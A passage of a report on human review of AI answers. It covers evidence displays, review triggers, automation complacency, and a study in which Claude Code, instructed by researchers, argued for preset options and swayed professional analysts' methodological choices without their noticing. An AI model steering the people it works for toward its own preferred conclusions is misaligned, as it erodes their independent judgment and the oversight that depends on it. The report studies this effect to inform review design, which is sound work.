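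*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks a model's answer about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. Its 26 participants wrote a text using this interface and a plainer one. With the evidence interface, they trusted the model significantly less (p = 0.015) but didn't rely on it significantly less (p = 0.313), and their confidence in their own work stayed about the same. One possible reason is that learning the interface took attention away from the writing. Reviewers could therefore say that a warning makes them more cautious even if it doesn't improve their work.

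*U-Lens* (2026) came closer to simulating a review budget. Its 18 participants could verify only a limited number of statements in a long answer before preparing a reliable version for someone else. The study compared a new display with one that had simple confidence cues, so it can't show how much either improves on having no cues. The participants were 18 to 26 years old and used language models regularly, but weren't experts in the subject.

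In all these studies of displays, people decide what to do with the information they see. A review trigger makes part of that decision automatically by selecting which answers an expert sees, so a signal that doesn't help people when displayed could still work as a trigger. But the expert still has to judge each selected answer, often with the model's answer and reasoning on the screen.

### Experts who follow the agent's preference

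More than a third of Claude Code's stops offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tested how independently people make such choices. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press report, describes the design. The analysts had four choices of method to make, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers randomly picked one option and instructed the agent to favour it. The agent argued for that option without distorting the data, and the analysts didn't know about the instruction.

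The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Some had stated a preference before they heard its arguments. Of these, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% switched when it agreed with them. Since the agent's side was random, this group would have ended up with its option about 77% of the time (the average of 94% and 60%), so the analysts who hadn't stated a preference must have followed it more than 86% of the time. Asking reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the model's might therefore help a little, although people who state a view early may simply hold it more firmly.

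Although 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% said where the arguments came from. A team could easily be misled if it reads its reviewers' written reasons to check that they are thinking for themselves.

The influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, reports one-sided p-values of 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main model. Two-sided tests would roughly double these, so both would be above the usual 0.05 threshold.

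Following the agent did no obvious harm here, because both options were defensible. Of the 50 analysts who worked with an agent, 3 made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of another 11 who chose to work without one. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented errors.

TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro with 3,132 people. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know, but the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. With those suggestions, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and people's confidence in their answers nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The participants were not expert reviewers, and every suggestion was wrong, whereas a review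 queue contains a mixture of right and wrong answers.

### Answers without a flag

A review trigger also affects the people who receive the answers it doesn't flag. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia says employees can stop checking an AI system after it has worked reliably for months, because they learn that checking rarely changes the result. Someone who knows that experts review the doubtful answers may reasonably check the others less.

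Suppose readers normally notice 30% of the errors that reach them, but only 10% once they treat the lack of a flag as approval. In Wang's test of Qwen3-8B, scaled to 1,000 answers, sending the 20% with the lowest P(True) to experts caught 111 of 301 errors. Readers who trusted the unflagged answers would notice 19 of the remaining 190, for a total of 130. Random review would catch only 60, but readers who stayed alert would notice another 72, for a total of 132, so the trigger would have no advantage. The stronger signal in the earlier example, which caught 110 of 200 errors, would keep its advantage, with a total of 119 even with less alert readers, compared with 88 for random review and alert readers. The 30% and 10% are invented, but a team can measure its own rates by planting known errors among the unflagged answers and counting how many its readers report.
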